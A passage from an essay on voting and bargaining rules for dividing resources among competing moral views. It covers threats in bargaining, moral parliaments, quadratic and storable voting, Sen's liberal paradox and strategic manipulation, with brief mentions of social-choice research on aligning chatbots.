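Coordination also doesn't ensure a good result. Forethought worries that people might jointly fund excessive punishment, or leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which it considers to have no value. Supporters of N would consider those preserves a success, so Forethought is already taking a side in the dispute the world body has to settle.

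Forethought also argues that even a dictator might fund shared goods through "evidential cooperation in large worlds", which means treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar minds choose elsewhere in a vast universe. Anyone who keeps their resources then has reason to think that similar minds do the same, so there is no advantage in leaving the funding to them. This argument would only influence people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice, so the world body couldn't rely on it.

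### How many people should hold power

If shared goods need many contributors, it matters how many people control the resources. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates the best number from the standpoint of a single linear moral view, the one its author would accept after reflection. The main model has a small proportion p of people who are committed to that view and a small proportion q of rivals, who have incompatible linear values. Everyone else is satisfied with resources near home, so the committed people and the rivals divide the distant resources between them. With N randomly chosen people in power, the committed people can expect a share of

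(p / (p + q)) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ).

If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the expected share is about 1 per cent with 100 people in power, 9 per cent with 1,000 and 43 per cent with 10,000. It can't rise above 50 per cent, because adding people brings in, on average, as many rivals as committed people. Estimates of p range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million.

Another model estimates how many people it takes to fund a shared good. Its assumption is that people value the good anywhere from a millionth as much as their private projects to just as much, with each tenfold range equally likely. In that case, 1,000 people would be enough half the time, and a million would always be enough. Having more people in power could also improve moral reflection. A single ruler might be surrounded by flatterers, and it might take up to about 10,000 people to include somebody who takes rare views seriously.

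However, a larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. If one such person could succeed alone, the best number of people in power is only about 10,000 in the main model. The author estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million, but thinks the true figure is probably higher because the models leave out fairness and how small groups seize power.

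The exact numbers are guesses, but the models suggest that moving from one ruler to thousands of people matters much more than moving from millions to billions. This is not a good argument for restricting the vote, because the models measure only the success of one moral view and classify people who want space left untouched as rivals to it. The danger from destroyers also comes from owners who can act alone, whereas a voter needs many others to agree.

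### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of size 1, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. If A's share is x, the Nash solution maximises x(1 − x), so each gets 0.5. Now suppose A credibly commits to harming B if talks fail, which lowers B's disagreement point to −0.4. The solution then maximises x(1.4 − x), so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. A gains 0.2 without adding to the pie or carrying out the threat.

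In general, A's share of the pie is

(1 + d_A − d_B) / 2,

where d_A and d_B are the values of the disagreement point to A and B. If harming B would also cost A 0.4, A's share would return to 0.5. A threat therefore pays only if it would hurt the victim more than the person who makes it.

This is why threats are most dangerous to people who give heavy weight to bad outcomes. Suppose A threatens to spend 0.04 of the pie on creating suffering. If B thinks this suffering would be as bad as 0.04 of the pie would be good, the harm to B equals what A would spend, and A gains nothing. If B thinks it would be ten times worse, the harm is 0.4 and A's share rises to 0.68. People who refuse on principle to make threats can still lose resources to those who do, even if nobody carries one out.

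If some people carry out their threats, the future can lose most of its value. Forethought considers which kinds of moral view would still be mostly satisfied through trade.

| How a view values the future | If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value levels off, goods can offset bads, and bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
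| Value levels off, goods can offset bads, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value levels off, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear value, and bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain | Unlikely, unless other views are resource-compatible |
| Linear value, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless other views are resource-compatible |

There is little public research on this subject, partly because researchers worry that publicity would encourage threats. Forethought has not studied threats in depth either, so these judgments are tentative.

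The world body could avoid rewarding threats by setting the disagreement point itself. In the pie example, if it kept both parties at 0 whatever A said, A would get 0.5. When dividing galaxies, it could base the disagreement point on what each group would do with its own share, ignoring anything planned only to extract concessions. One test is whether the group would still carry out the plan if nobody else could find out or respond. A plan to farm animals for food would pass, even if it horrified others, but a plan to breed animals and torture them unless others made concessions would fail.

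The body can't simply ignore every use that someone else objects to. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, a donor torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If each theory controlled half of her money, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria prevention. The theories score the result as

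10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Spending all the money on malaria prevention is the Nash solution. It gives each theory 3, compared with 0 if the two halves are spent separately. Separate spending involves no threat, since each half would go to whatever its theory ranks highest.

Such a rule would also need enforcement. If A could still carry out its threat, B might secretly give in. The body would have to prevent the harm, cancel any agreement made under threat and take away whatever the threatener had gained. Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or accepted by everyone. Groups that expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose the rule, so the body would do best to adopt it before anyone knows who those groups are.

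### Moral parliaments

In a *moral parliament*, imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of moral theories. Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* as a method for one person who is unsure which theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can propose new options or trade their votes on one issue for votes on another. They then decide by *proportional chances voting*, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

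Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in one that forbids eating pork. She would order the pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish with the highest chance of being permissible, which is 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably agree on the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the linguine and none strongly opposes the curry.

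The element of chance encourages such compromises. Suppose 60 delegates want X and 40 want Y. Each side values its favourite at 100, the other side's at 0 and a compromise at 80. Under majority rule, the majority can choose X without compromising. Under proportional chances voting, if everyone votes for their favourite, X has a 60% chance of winning, so the expected value is 60 for the majority and 40 for the minority. Both sides would therefore prefer the compromise.

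A very small group gains less from this. If 99 delegates wanted X and one wanted Y, the 99 would expect 99 without a deal, so they would accept only a compromise that required them to give up almost nothing. But they would still have a reason to look for one, which they would not have under majority rule.

Newberry and Ord also suggest that some moral parliaments could choose compromises that adding up scores would never select. Suppose one option scores 10 for one theory and 1 for another, a second option scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 for both. However the theories are weighted, one of the two extreme options has a higher total than the compromise. But proportional chances voting may not lead to the compromise either, because a coin toss between the extremes gives each theory 5.5 on average, and delegates who maximise their expected score would prefer that.

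A lottery can also pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the delegates believe there will be a lottery, and then choosing the option with the most votes. This works for imaginary delegates, because the theorist can stipulate what they believe, but real delegates would soon notice that the option with the most votes always wins.

Someone also has to decide how many issues to put before the parliament at once. If it votes on each issue separately, it can run into the cycles and self-defeating series of choices described earlier. If it considers every future decision together, the delegates can make much better deals, but nobody could work out what they would agree to. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense, which gives the world body little guidance on whether to allocate galaxies one at a time or all at once.

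### Giving each theory its own resources

A rival approach gives each theory a share of the resources instead of a vote. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Each theory receives a share of the donor's money equal to the donor's credence in it, which it can spend or trade. In this case the two theories have nothing to trade, so 60 per cent goes to global health and 40 per cent to future generations.

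The disagreement point is now a guaranteed share of the resources instead of a chance of controlling all of them, which matters when some parties are risk-averse. Suppose a share h of the money is worth √h on the health theory. A certain 36 per cent is as good on that theory as a 60 per cent chance of everything, since √0.36 = 0.6. If the other theory is risk-neutral and the two bargain from that lottery, the health theory gets only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's share. The same objection applies to a world body that uses a lottery as its disagreement point. Supporters of C who would be nearly satisfied with a small share would have to bargain knowing that they might get nothing if no agreement were reached.

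Ownership can also concentrate each theory's influence on the decisions that matter most to it. In another of Lloyd's examples, a donor divides her credence equally between two theories and has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. One theory gives most weight to a project that needs money now, and the other to a project that needs it later. If the theories split the money equally in both periods, each gets a value of 750. If one controls all the spending now and the other controls it all later, each gets 1,100.

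When a resource can't be divided and there is only one choice to make, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the person's credence in it. The theories can make contracts before the draw. But if someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and the theories can't make a deal, there is a one in ten chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which removes the risk but leaves the less likely theory with no chance of winning.

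Lloyd also replaces the Nash solution with a rule that uses only each party's ranking of the possible bargains. For each bargain, the rule calculates the fraction of the efficient and mutually acceptable bargains that each party ranks no higher than that one. It picks the bargain for which the lowest of the parties' fractions is as high as possible. The Nash solution normally assumes that theories evaluate gambles by their average value, but this rule can include theories that don't.

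### A working parliament

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software that simulates a moral parliament. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues tried it on six invented participants, including a utilitarian, a libertarian and one who always helps the people in most immediate danger. The researchers specified how much weight each participant gives to things such as children's health, future people and autonomy, then estimated how much each candidate project would contribute to each of these. In one case, the participants had to divide a budget for fighting COVID-19 between five projects, and the result depended heavily on the method used to divide the budget.

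| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Borda count | Encouraging people to get vaccinated |
| Approval voting | Encouraging vaccination and researching a better vaccine |
| Sum of scores | Vaccine research only |
| Helping the least satisfied participant | Almost evenly across all five projects |
| Bargaining methods | Several projects, but nothing for enforcing mask rules |

Following the most popular worldview gave no result because each worldview had one supporter. Clatterbuck and colleagues then added more participants who favoured vaccine research. Almost every method then allocated more to that research, but the increase was smaller under bargaining because the other participants still controlled part of the budget.

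In a second case, about maternal health, each participant's share often went to the slightly better of two similar projects, leaving the other with nothing even though the participants liked it almost as much. When the researchers assumed that extra money would do less and less good, most methods divided the budget much more evenly. In a third case, about global health, voting slightly favoured treating malaria in adults over preventing it in children, probably partly because four of the six participants counted benefits to adults more than twice as heavily as benefits to children. The software also has trouble with absolute prohibitions, because it adds up a project's good and bad features.

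These simulations can't show what real people would choose, but they are an easy way to find out how much the allocation depends on the rule. The world body could run a similar test before its vote and publish the results. If every rule gave N a large share, for example, there would be little point in arguing about which one to use.

### When the delegates represent people

A parliament for one person assigns seats by her credence in each theory, while a parliament for a population assigns them by the number of supporters. W's faction would get 40 per cent of the seats because 40 per cent of the voters support it, however likely its view is to be right. Someone deciding alone might reasonably save effort by ignoring a theory in which she had 0.1 per cent credence. But 0.1 per cent of humanity is about eight million people, who could fairly complain if the parliament ignored them.

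Voters may also be unsure of their own values. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest giving every person the same number of delegates and dividing them according to that person's credences. If each person had ten delegates, someone who leaned towards W could send six for W and four for N. This would leave the parliament more room for compromise than making every voter choose a side.

The disagreement point, meaning the outcome if bargaining fails, also changes when the bargainers are populations rather than one person's moral theories. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt note that one person's theories bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Populations that fail to agree might fight, or race to settle space first. If the body uses equal shares as the disagreement point, a powerful faction may walk out. If it uses the likely result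 of a fight, the strong will get more than their numbers justify. The case for equal shares is therefore strongest early on, while no faction is confident of winning.

Finally, people need things besides the success of their moral views. A delegate for N in one person's imaginary parliament would never sell a galaxy to buy medicine, but a poor community that supported N might. The world body could prevent such sales by letting groups exchange distant resources only for other distant resources. This restriction might also make some agreements easier. Tomasik notes that people tend to become less willing to compromise when offered money for something they hold sacred, but are more open to exchanging it for something else they hold sacred.

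## Protecting minority value systems

A group can own a fair share of the galaxies and still lose most of what it wants if the world body regulates how owners use them. Suppose 40 of the hundred voters want to live as digital minds, and the other 60 find the idea mildly distasteful. The 60 could ban digital life everywhere by simple majority, although most of them would never meet a digital person. Forethought warns that majorities could prevent very valuable futures by banning things they don't especially value but minorities do.

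In an example from *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015), a park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, while 11,000 others would pay $2 each to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, and the community loses a net benefit of $978,000. Taking turns in the minority doesn't help much. Suppose every project gives two groups 100 each, while a third group loses 300. Each project passes by two groups to one, but after each group has lost once, all three are 100 worse off than when they started.

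### Rights, vetoes and reserved shares

Rights can protect minorities by excluding some questions from the vote. If the body's charter let every group live as it liked in its own galaxies, the 60 could not ban digital life. But someone has to write the list of rights before the first vote, and will miss some protections that later minorities need. Judges then have to interpret the list, and majorities usually influence who becomes a judge. Rights can also be too broad. A right to an untouched cosmos would give N everything it wants without a vote, and an unlimited right to do anything in one's own galaxy would protect a torturer.

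Vetoes and supermajorities protect minorities without a list. If any change needs more than 75 votes out of 100, any 25 voters can block it. But this rule favors whoever likes things as they are. While the galaxies are empty, N's 25 supporters could keep them empty, even though the other 75 voters prefer C. Once settlers had arrived, the same rule would protect the settlers. A veto also doesn't help a minority that needs the voting body to act, for example to stop cruelty on someone else's planet.

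Reserved shares avoid this bias, and the fair-share rules described earlier show how to calculate them. Forethought recommends giving a small share to views that are easy to satisfy, because everyone else would give up so little. Even 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies is about 200 million. However, a majority that can ban digital life can make the digital group's share almost worthless, so the group also needs a right against such a ban. Shares also fail when two groups want the same place. Some religious Jews hope to rebuild the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the al-Aqsa Mosque stands, and neither they nor the Muslims who worship there would accept resources elsewhere instead.

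### Letting intense minorities win sometimes

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that an intense minority should be able to defeat an indifferent majority, but saw no practical way to tell how strongly people really felt. The Spartans had a crude method. Their assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house decided which shout was louder. A passionate minority could outshout a lukewarm majority, but people gave nothing up by shouting louder, so they could exaggerate.

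*Quadratic voting* puts a price on exaggeration. A voter can cast several votes on one question, but v votes cost v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If each vote is worth s credits to her, she does best by maximising

sv − v²,

which gives v = s/2. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. At a fixed price per vote, she would buy either none or as many as she could afford. According to *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), the quadratic price is the only one with this property.

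Suppose each of the 60 people who want to ban digital life has a preference of strength 1 and buys one vote, while each of the 40 who oppose the ban has a preference of strength 3 and buys three. The ban fails by 120 votes to 60.

This result depends on what the credits are. Posner and Weyl propose that voters pay in money and that the proceeds be divided equally among everyone. That would give rich people more influence than poorer people with equally strong convictions. The body could instead give everyone the same number of credits to spend across several questions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) contrasts quadratic voting with score voting, in which assigning points uses up no credits and nothing discourages extreme scores.

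With equal budgets, though, votes show only how much a person cares about one question compared with the others. Suppose each voter has 10 credits, and there is a second question, whether to keep the solar system as a park. The 40 care three times as much about digital life as about the park, and the 60 care three times as much about the park. Each voter buys three votes on the question they care about more for 9 credits and one vote on the other for 1 credit. If the two groups disagree on both questions, the minority wins on digital life by 120 to 60 and loses on the park by 180 to 40.

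If digital life were the only question, everyone would spend all 10 credits on it, and the majority would win by about 190 to 126. Equal budgets therefore give a minority no protection in a single vote on W, C or N. They also give no extra influence to people who care intensely about every question, because those people have no question on which they would willingly spend less.

The minority also wins only if the majority spends honestly. If the 60 knew they would win easily on the park, they could put 5 credits on each question and have about 134 votes on both. The 40 would then lose on digital life even if they spent everything on it, because they would have only 126 votes. With three such questions, an even split would give the 60 only about 110 votes on each, so the 40 could win one of them.

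Even without such coordination, the usual argument for quadratic voting assumes that an extra vote is equally likely to tip the result whoever casts it. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* proves this assumption false for voters who respond to each other's strategies. It also proves that quadratic voting's inefficiency disappears as the electorate grows, but that result is about buying votes, not spending a fixed budget across several questions.

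A more serious problem is that the rule gives strong preferences more weight whether people are defending their own lives or interfering in other people's. If the 40 were zealots who wanted to ban digital life, and the 60 mildly wanted to keep it legal, the ban would pass by 120 to 60.

### Trials of quadratic and storable votes

Politicians in Colorado have used quadratic voting to decide which bills to fund. In 2018 each Democrat in the state's House of Representatives had 15 equal votes, which produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals, according to The Colorado Sun. In 2019 the 41 House Democrats instead had 100 tokens each to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all 100 on one bill, which would have bought ten votes, according to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. The vote produced a clear order of priorities, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*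 by RadicalxChange, the foundation that helped to run it. Legislators and state agencies kept using the method until 2023, though its anonymous polls later led to legal challenges, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*. The trial showed that busy people can use the system. It provides little evidence about protecting minorities, because the voters were members of one party choosing what to fund, with no hostile majority trying to ban anything.

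Casella and Sanchez (2017) ran a more direct test in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. They asked 647 Californians, recruited online, how they would vote on four real proposals, including one that would have made police report undocumented immigrants. Participants also divided 100 points between the proposals to show how much each mattered to them. Half then used a simple form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast one ordinary vote on each proposal or vote on fewer proposals with more weight, up to a weight of 2 if they voted on only one. The others used *storable votes*, in which they cast one ordinary vote on each proposal and added a bonus vote to a proposal of their choice.

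Neither system changed any of the four results. The immigration proposal came closest, failing by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half's answers and tried several assumptions about how people would vote. A minority won on at least one proposal in 30 per cent of simulations with quadratic voting and 35 per cent with storable votes.

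Each system's score was the share of the possible improvement over random decisions that it achieved, counted in participants' points. Quadratic voting achieved 98 per cent, against 94 per cent for majority rule with the same voters. Storable votes achieved 85 per cent, against 71 per cent for majority rule. These differences were not statistically significant. In simulations that used participants' actual votes, 36 per cent of those with a minority victory under quadratic voting left people worse off overall than majority rule would have, as did 28 per cent under storable votes. Participants also concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heavy vote, when only 24 per cent should have done so given their points.

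In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman predicted that a minority that saves its votes for the most important questions can win occasionally, but only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. Their laboratory experiments matched this prediction. On ordinary political questions, both systems seem to give minorities some victories with little overall loss. Nobody has tested them on questions where each side thinks the other's position is a moral catastrophe. The majority is unlikely to care only a little about those questions.

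### Sen's liberal paradox

A *nosy preference* is a preference about what others do with their own share, such as wanting to ban digital life in other people's galaxies. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argued that some matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, should be yours to decide even if a "nosey" majority disagrees. He proved that even very limited rights of this kind can conflict with a unanimous preference.

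In his example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would most like Prude to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Lewd's ranking | Prude's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Prude reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Middle | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it |
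| Worst | Nobody reads it | Lewd reads it |

If Lewd and Prude each have the right to decide whether to read the book, the collective ranking must put "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it" by Lewd's right, and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it" by Prude's. But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the collective ranking is a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the general theorem, no rule can simultaneously accept every combination of rankings, avoid cycles, follow unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

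Similarly, if each group controls its own galaxies, they may end up with one arrangement when all of them would prefer another. One way out is a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. But the contract needs enforcement, since Prude could throw the book away once Lewd had given it up. Several philosophers and economists think Sen described rights wrongly. They think a right gives people control over their own actions and lets them trade that control away, but does not determine how society must rank whole states of the world.

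Another way to avoid the conflict is to disregard nosy preferences. If Lewd and Prude each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and Prude would not.

### Bargaining twice

A proposal for AI systems that would act for everyone alive discounts nosy preferences without ignoring them completely. It has the parties bargain twice. In the first round, each person's utility function leaves out their views about other people's lives. Let xᵢ be what happens in person i's own life, x₋ᵢ what happens in everyone else's, and y the facts that nobody can observe. The first round replaces uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) with

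max over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y),

which is how good the outcome would be for i if everyone else lived exactly as i wished. The result of this round becomes the disagreement point for a second round, in which people bargain with their full preferences.

Suppose traditionalists want to stay biological and hate the idea of digital life, while digital settlers don't mind how the traditionalists live. If the two groups don't reach a bargain, the outcome is worth 0 to both.

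| Arrangement | Traditionalists, other lives disregarded | Traditionalists, full preferences | Digital settlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may become digital | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Digital life is legal everywhere | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Digital life is legal only far away, and the traditionalists give up some galaxies | 8 | 5 | 11 |

In a single bargain with full preferences, the traditionalists get the ban because it has the highest product, 10 × 6 = 60. With two rounds, the first ignores the traditionalists' objection, so it makes digital life legal everywhere, which then has the highest product, 10 × 10 = 100. The second round starts from 1 for the traditionalists and 10 for the settlers. Only the third arrangement is better for both, so they choose it. The traditionalists can still act on their objection, but they have to give the settlers something in return.

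This protects minorities well, and it would also protect a hated individual whom millions of people wanted to punish. But the first round ignores compassionate preferences about other people's lives as well as prudish ones. A person who can't bear the thought of torture in someone else's galaxy has to bargain as if everyone there were happy, then give up resources in the second round to stop the torture. Animals, future people and newly created minds are not represented in either round, so they depend on voters who care enough to give up resources for them. N's supporters would also do badly, because their main demand is about what other people do, which leaves them almost nothing to ask for in the first round.

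### Uses that others regard as atrocities

Suppose five of the hundred voters want to fill their share with simulated tyrants who suffer forever for their crimes. These voters sincerely believe this is justice, but everyone else thinks it would be an atrocity. A proportional division would give the five about a billion galaxies.

The body could exclude the view by taking away the five's votes. Whoever draws up the electoral roll would then decide, before any ballot, which views were too abhorrent to count. This is the most dangerous of the available responses because it carries the risk of abuse described earlier. Even a seemingly neutral test, such as excluding everyone who would rather see negotiations fail than compromise, might exclude people who refuse to compromise because they want to prevent suffering. Exclusion would also silence the five on questions unrelated to punishment.

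A cap on the view's share would let the five keep their votes. The charter's drafters, or a later majority, would set the cap. If it were one part in a thousand, the five could use about 20 million galaxies for punishment instead of a billion. This would prevent 98 per cent of the suffering, but the body would be officially permitting the rest. Caps make more sense for uses that others find wasteful, such as endless shrines to oneself, than for uses they think should not exist at all.

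If the other voters gave the five extra galaxies to stop the punishments, the two sides would settle the terms between themselves. Suppose the five value a galaxy of punishments at 10 and a galaxy of their next favourite use at 8. Their 5 per cent of the galaxies is worth 5 × 10 = 50 to them. They would accept 6.25 per cent for the other use, because 6.25 × 8 is also 50, and the other 95 voters would give up only 1.25 per cent of all the galaxies. But if the five valued the next favourite use at only 0.5, they would want every galaxy in exchange. Such trades also give other people a reason to adopt or fake horrible plans, which brings back the problem of extortion. If the simulated tyrants can suffer, their fate would depend on how many galaxies the five demanded.

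The remaining option is to agree, before dividing anything, on which outcomes to prevent. The whole electorate would vote on each ban, which could require, say, 90 votes out of 100. A ban on the punishment worlds would pass by 95 to 5, but the 60 voters could not ban digital life and N's 25 supporters could not ban settlement. The supermajority rule's bias towards inaction protects freedom here. The five voters who lost would also keep their votes and their billion galaxies, and could use them for anything else.

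However, a high threshold stops only atrocities that almost everyone condemns. Forethought puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms by 2025 at more than 70 billion, and points out that chickens can't organise or strike. Future designers could also create digital servants who never complain. If 11 of the hundred voters wanted to take factory farms to other galaxies, the other 89 could not stop them. Lowering the threshold to 60 votes would let the body protect the animals, but it would also let the majority ban digital life.

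The body could set a lower threshold for preventing serious harm to beings that can suffer than for banning uses that merely offend onlookers. This looks like the best of the four responses, because it limits what people may do without taking away their votes or their resources. But it would give a lot of power to whoever decided which beings can suffer, whether that was a court, a panel of scientists or the voters. Whoever decided would also have to rule on some uses that most people love. For example, if C's supporters wanted to take forests with them, they would also take predators and parasites, and some people who care about animals would regard a galaxy full of those as an atrocity.

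## Manipulating the procedure

Every rule so far treats each ballot as an honest report of the voter's views. But voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their views, and other people can try to change the options, the order of voting or the electorate.

Under the Borda count, C won with 110 points, against 105 for W and 85 for N. If 10 of W's 40 supporters falsely rank N above C, C falls to 100 points, N rises to 95 and W wins with 105. The lie is risky because each liar moves a point from C to N. W wins outright only if between 6 and 19 supporters lie. If all 40 lied, N, their least preferred option, would win with 125 points.

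### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The other rules compared earlier have the same weakness. In each row of the table, the liars prefer the new winner to the old one.

| Rule | Honest winner | Lie | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | W | 16 of C's 35 supporters vote for N | N, with 41 first choices |
| Runoff | W | 6 of C's supporters rank N first | N, by 60 to 40 over W |
| Simpson–Kramer | W | 16 of C's supporters rank N first | N, which loses by 18 at worst |
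| Borda | C | 6 of W's 40 supporters rank N above C | W, with 105 points |

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that accept every possible ranking, always pick exactly one winner without using chance, and allow at least three options to win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite of the options that can win.

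The theorem concerns lies by a single voter, but each group lie in the table contains one. If a group's members change their ballots one at a time and end up with a better result, at least one change must have improved the result for the person who made it.

One way to understand the theorem is to think of menus. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, explain that a strategyproof rule in effect offers each voter a menu of results that depends only on other people's ballots, and gives her the result she likes best from that menu. Borda doesn't always do this. Suppose five of W's supporters have already lied, so that W and C are tied, and that ties go to C. A sixth supporter can make W win by lying, so W is on her menu, but if she votes honestly, C wins. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator's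 menu contains every result and everyone else's contains only one.

### Drawing one ballot

Under *random dictatorship*, the body draws one ballot at random and that voter's first choice wins. W has a 40 per cent chance, C 35 per cent and N 25 per cent, as in the proportional chances voting described earlier. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot has an effect only if the body draws it, and then the voter gets whatever she put first. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if voters may have any preferences over three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that always choose an option every voter ranks first, when there is one.

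The main drawback of the draw is that a compromise can't win if nobody ranks it first. Suppose every voter values their first choice at 100, a hybrid use at 80 and everything else at 0. The draw is then worth 40 on average to W's supporters, 35 to C's and 25 to N's, so they would all do better with the hybrid, but it has no chance of being chosen. The five voters who wanted to punish simulated tyrants forever would also have a 5 per cent chance of getting every galaxy.

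A proportional division avoids that risk, and is worth just as much as the draw to someone with linear value for her own use.

### Voting on many small decisions

Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for strategyproof ways to combine preferences about an algorithm that makes many decisions, such as which patient should get a kidney. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person scores an option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a personal weight. An algorithm's *impact*, ψ, is the average amount of each feature that its choices produce, compared with choosing at random. If θᵢ is person i's list of weights, the algorithm is worth

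θᵢ · ψ

to her, which means multiplying each weight by the matching entry in ψ and adding up the results.

Because value adds up across decisions in this model, the body can hold a separate vote on each one. Every decision has two options, each ballot shows only which one the voter prefers, and extra support never makes an option less likely to win. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that all such rules are strategyproof, and that if everyone has the same preferences, the outcome is their shared ideal. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's result, which applies only when voters may have any preferences. Random dictatorship is one rule in this family. A single AI model that answers with the right amount of randomness can reproduce its average effects, exactly or as closely as anyone likes.

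In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible total welfare. This happens when a few people care enormously about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. But when Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices about kidneys, food donations, runaway trolleys and chatbot answers, they found that only a limited part of the possible welfare was lost. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed on how much it mattered. Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, however, some ended up worse off than if the algorithm had chosen at random.

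The world body could use this method to vote on one region of space at a time, but only if what voters want in one region doesn't depend on what happens in the others. A total utilitarian meets this condition, but a supporter of C who needs only one galaxy doesn't, because her vote on the second galaxy depends on whether she got the first.

### Controlling the order of voting

Whoever sets the order of pairwise votes on W, C and N can choose the winner, even if everyone votes honestly, because the option that enters last wins (see the section on rankings).

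Voters who see this coming can change the result, but the chair keeps much of the power. Suppose W faces C first and the winner faces N. W's supporters know that N would beat W in the second vote but lose to C, so they vote for C, which wins the first vote by 75 to 25 and then beats N. A chair who wants N and expects voters to think ahead can get it by putting W last. C then faces N first, and everyone knows that W would beat C in the second vote but lose to N. The first vote is then in effect a choice between W and N, and N wins by 60 to 40.

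The body can avoid successive votes by collecting full rankings once. If it votes on options in pairs, it could draw the order by lot after voters have submitted their rankings, though the winner would then depend on luck.

### Duplicate options

Listing two versions of W can make W lose a plurality vote, as the section on consultation showed, but under Borda a duplicate can help W. Suppose W's supporters nominate a slightly worse version of W, which every voter ranks just below the original. With four options, a first place is worth three points. W now gets 205 points, C and N get 145 each and the copy gets 105, so W overtakes C even though every voter ranks the options honestly. C's supporters could regain the lead by nominating two inferior copies of C, and W's supporters could take it back by adding one more copy of W.

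*Clones* are options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Independence of clones* requires that adding or removing a clone doesn't change whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins if none of them does. The runoff rule meets this condition. If W splits into versions with 22 and 18 first choices, the smaller one drops out first, its votes pass to the larger one, and the larger one wins as W did before. But only six of C's supporters need to lie to change the result of a runoff, so preventing one kind of manipulation can leave the body open to another.

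The condition also doesn't cover options that are merely similar. If even one voter ranks C between two versions of W, those versions aren't clones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for chatbots. The usual way of training them on human comparisons ranks answers much as the Borda count does, and language models produce many answers with nearly the same meaning.

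One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. The designer then doesn't have to find every duplicate, but must decide what counts as close. The world body would face the same difficulty. W's supporters may see biological and digital life as very different uses, while to N's supporters even W and C are two versions of settling space.

Halpern and colleagues also describe the *maximal lottery*, which gives each option a chance of winning. It sets the chances so that voters will, on average, favour an option drawn from it at least as much as one drawn from any other lottery. In the example, W gets 50 per cent, C 20 and N 30. Adding exact copies of an option only splits that option's chance among them, but adding near-copies can change the other options' chances, however close the copies are. Gibbard's 1977 result also implies that the maximal lottery isn't strategyproof.

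### Changing the voters, the questions or the count

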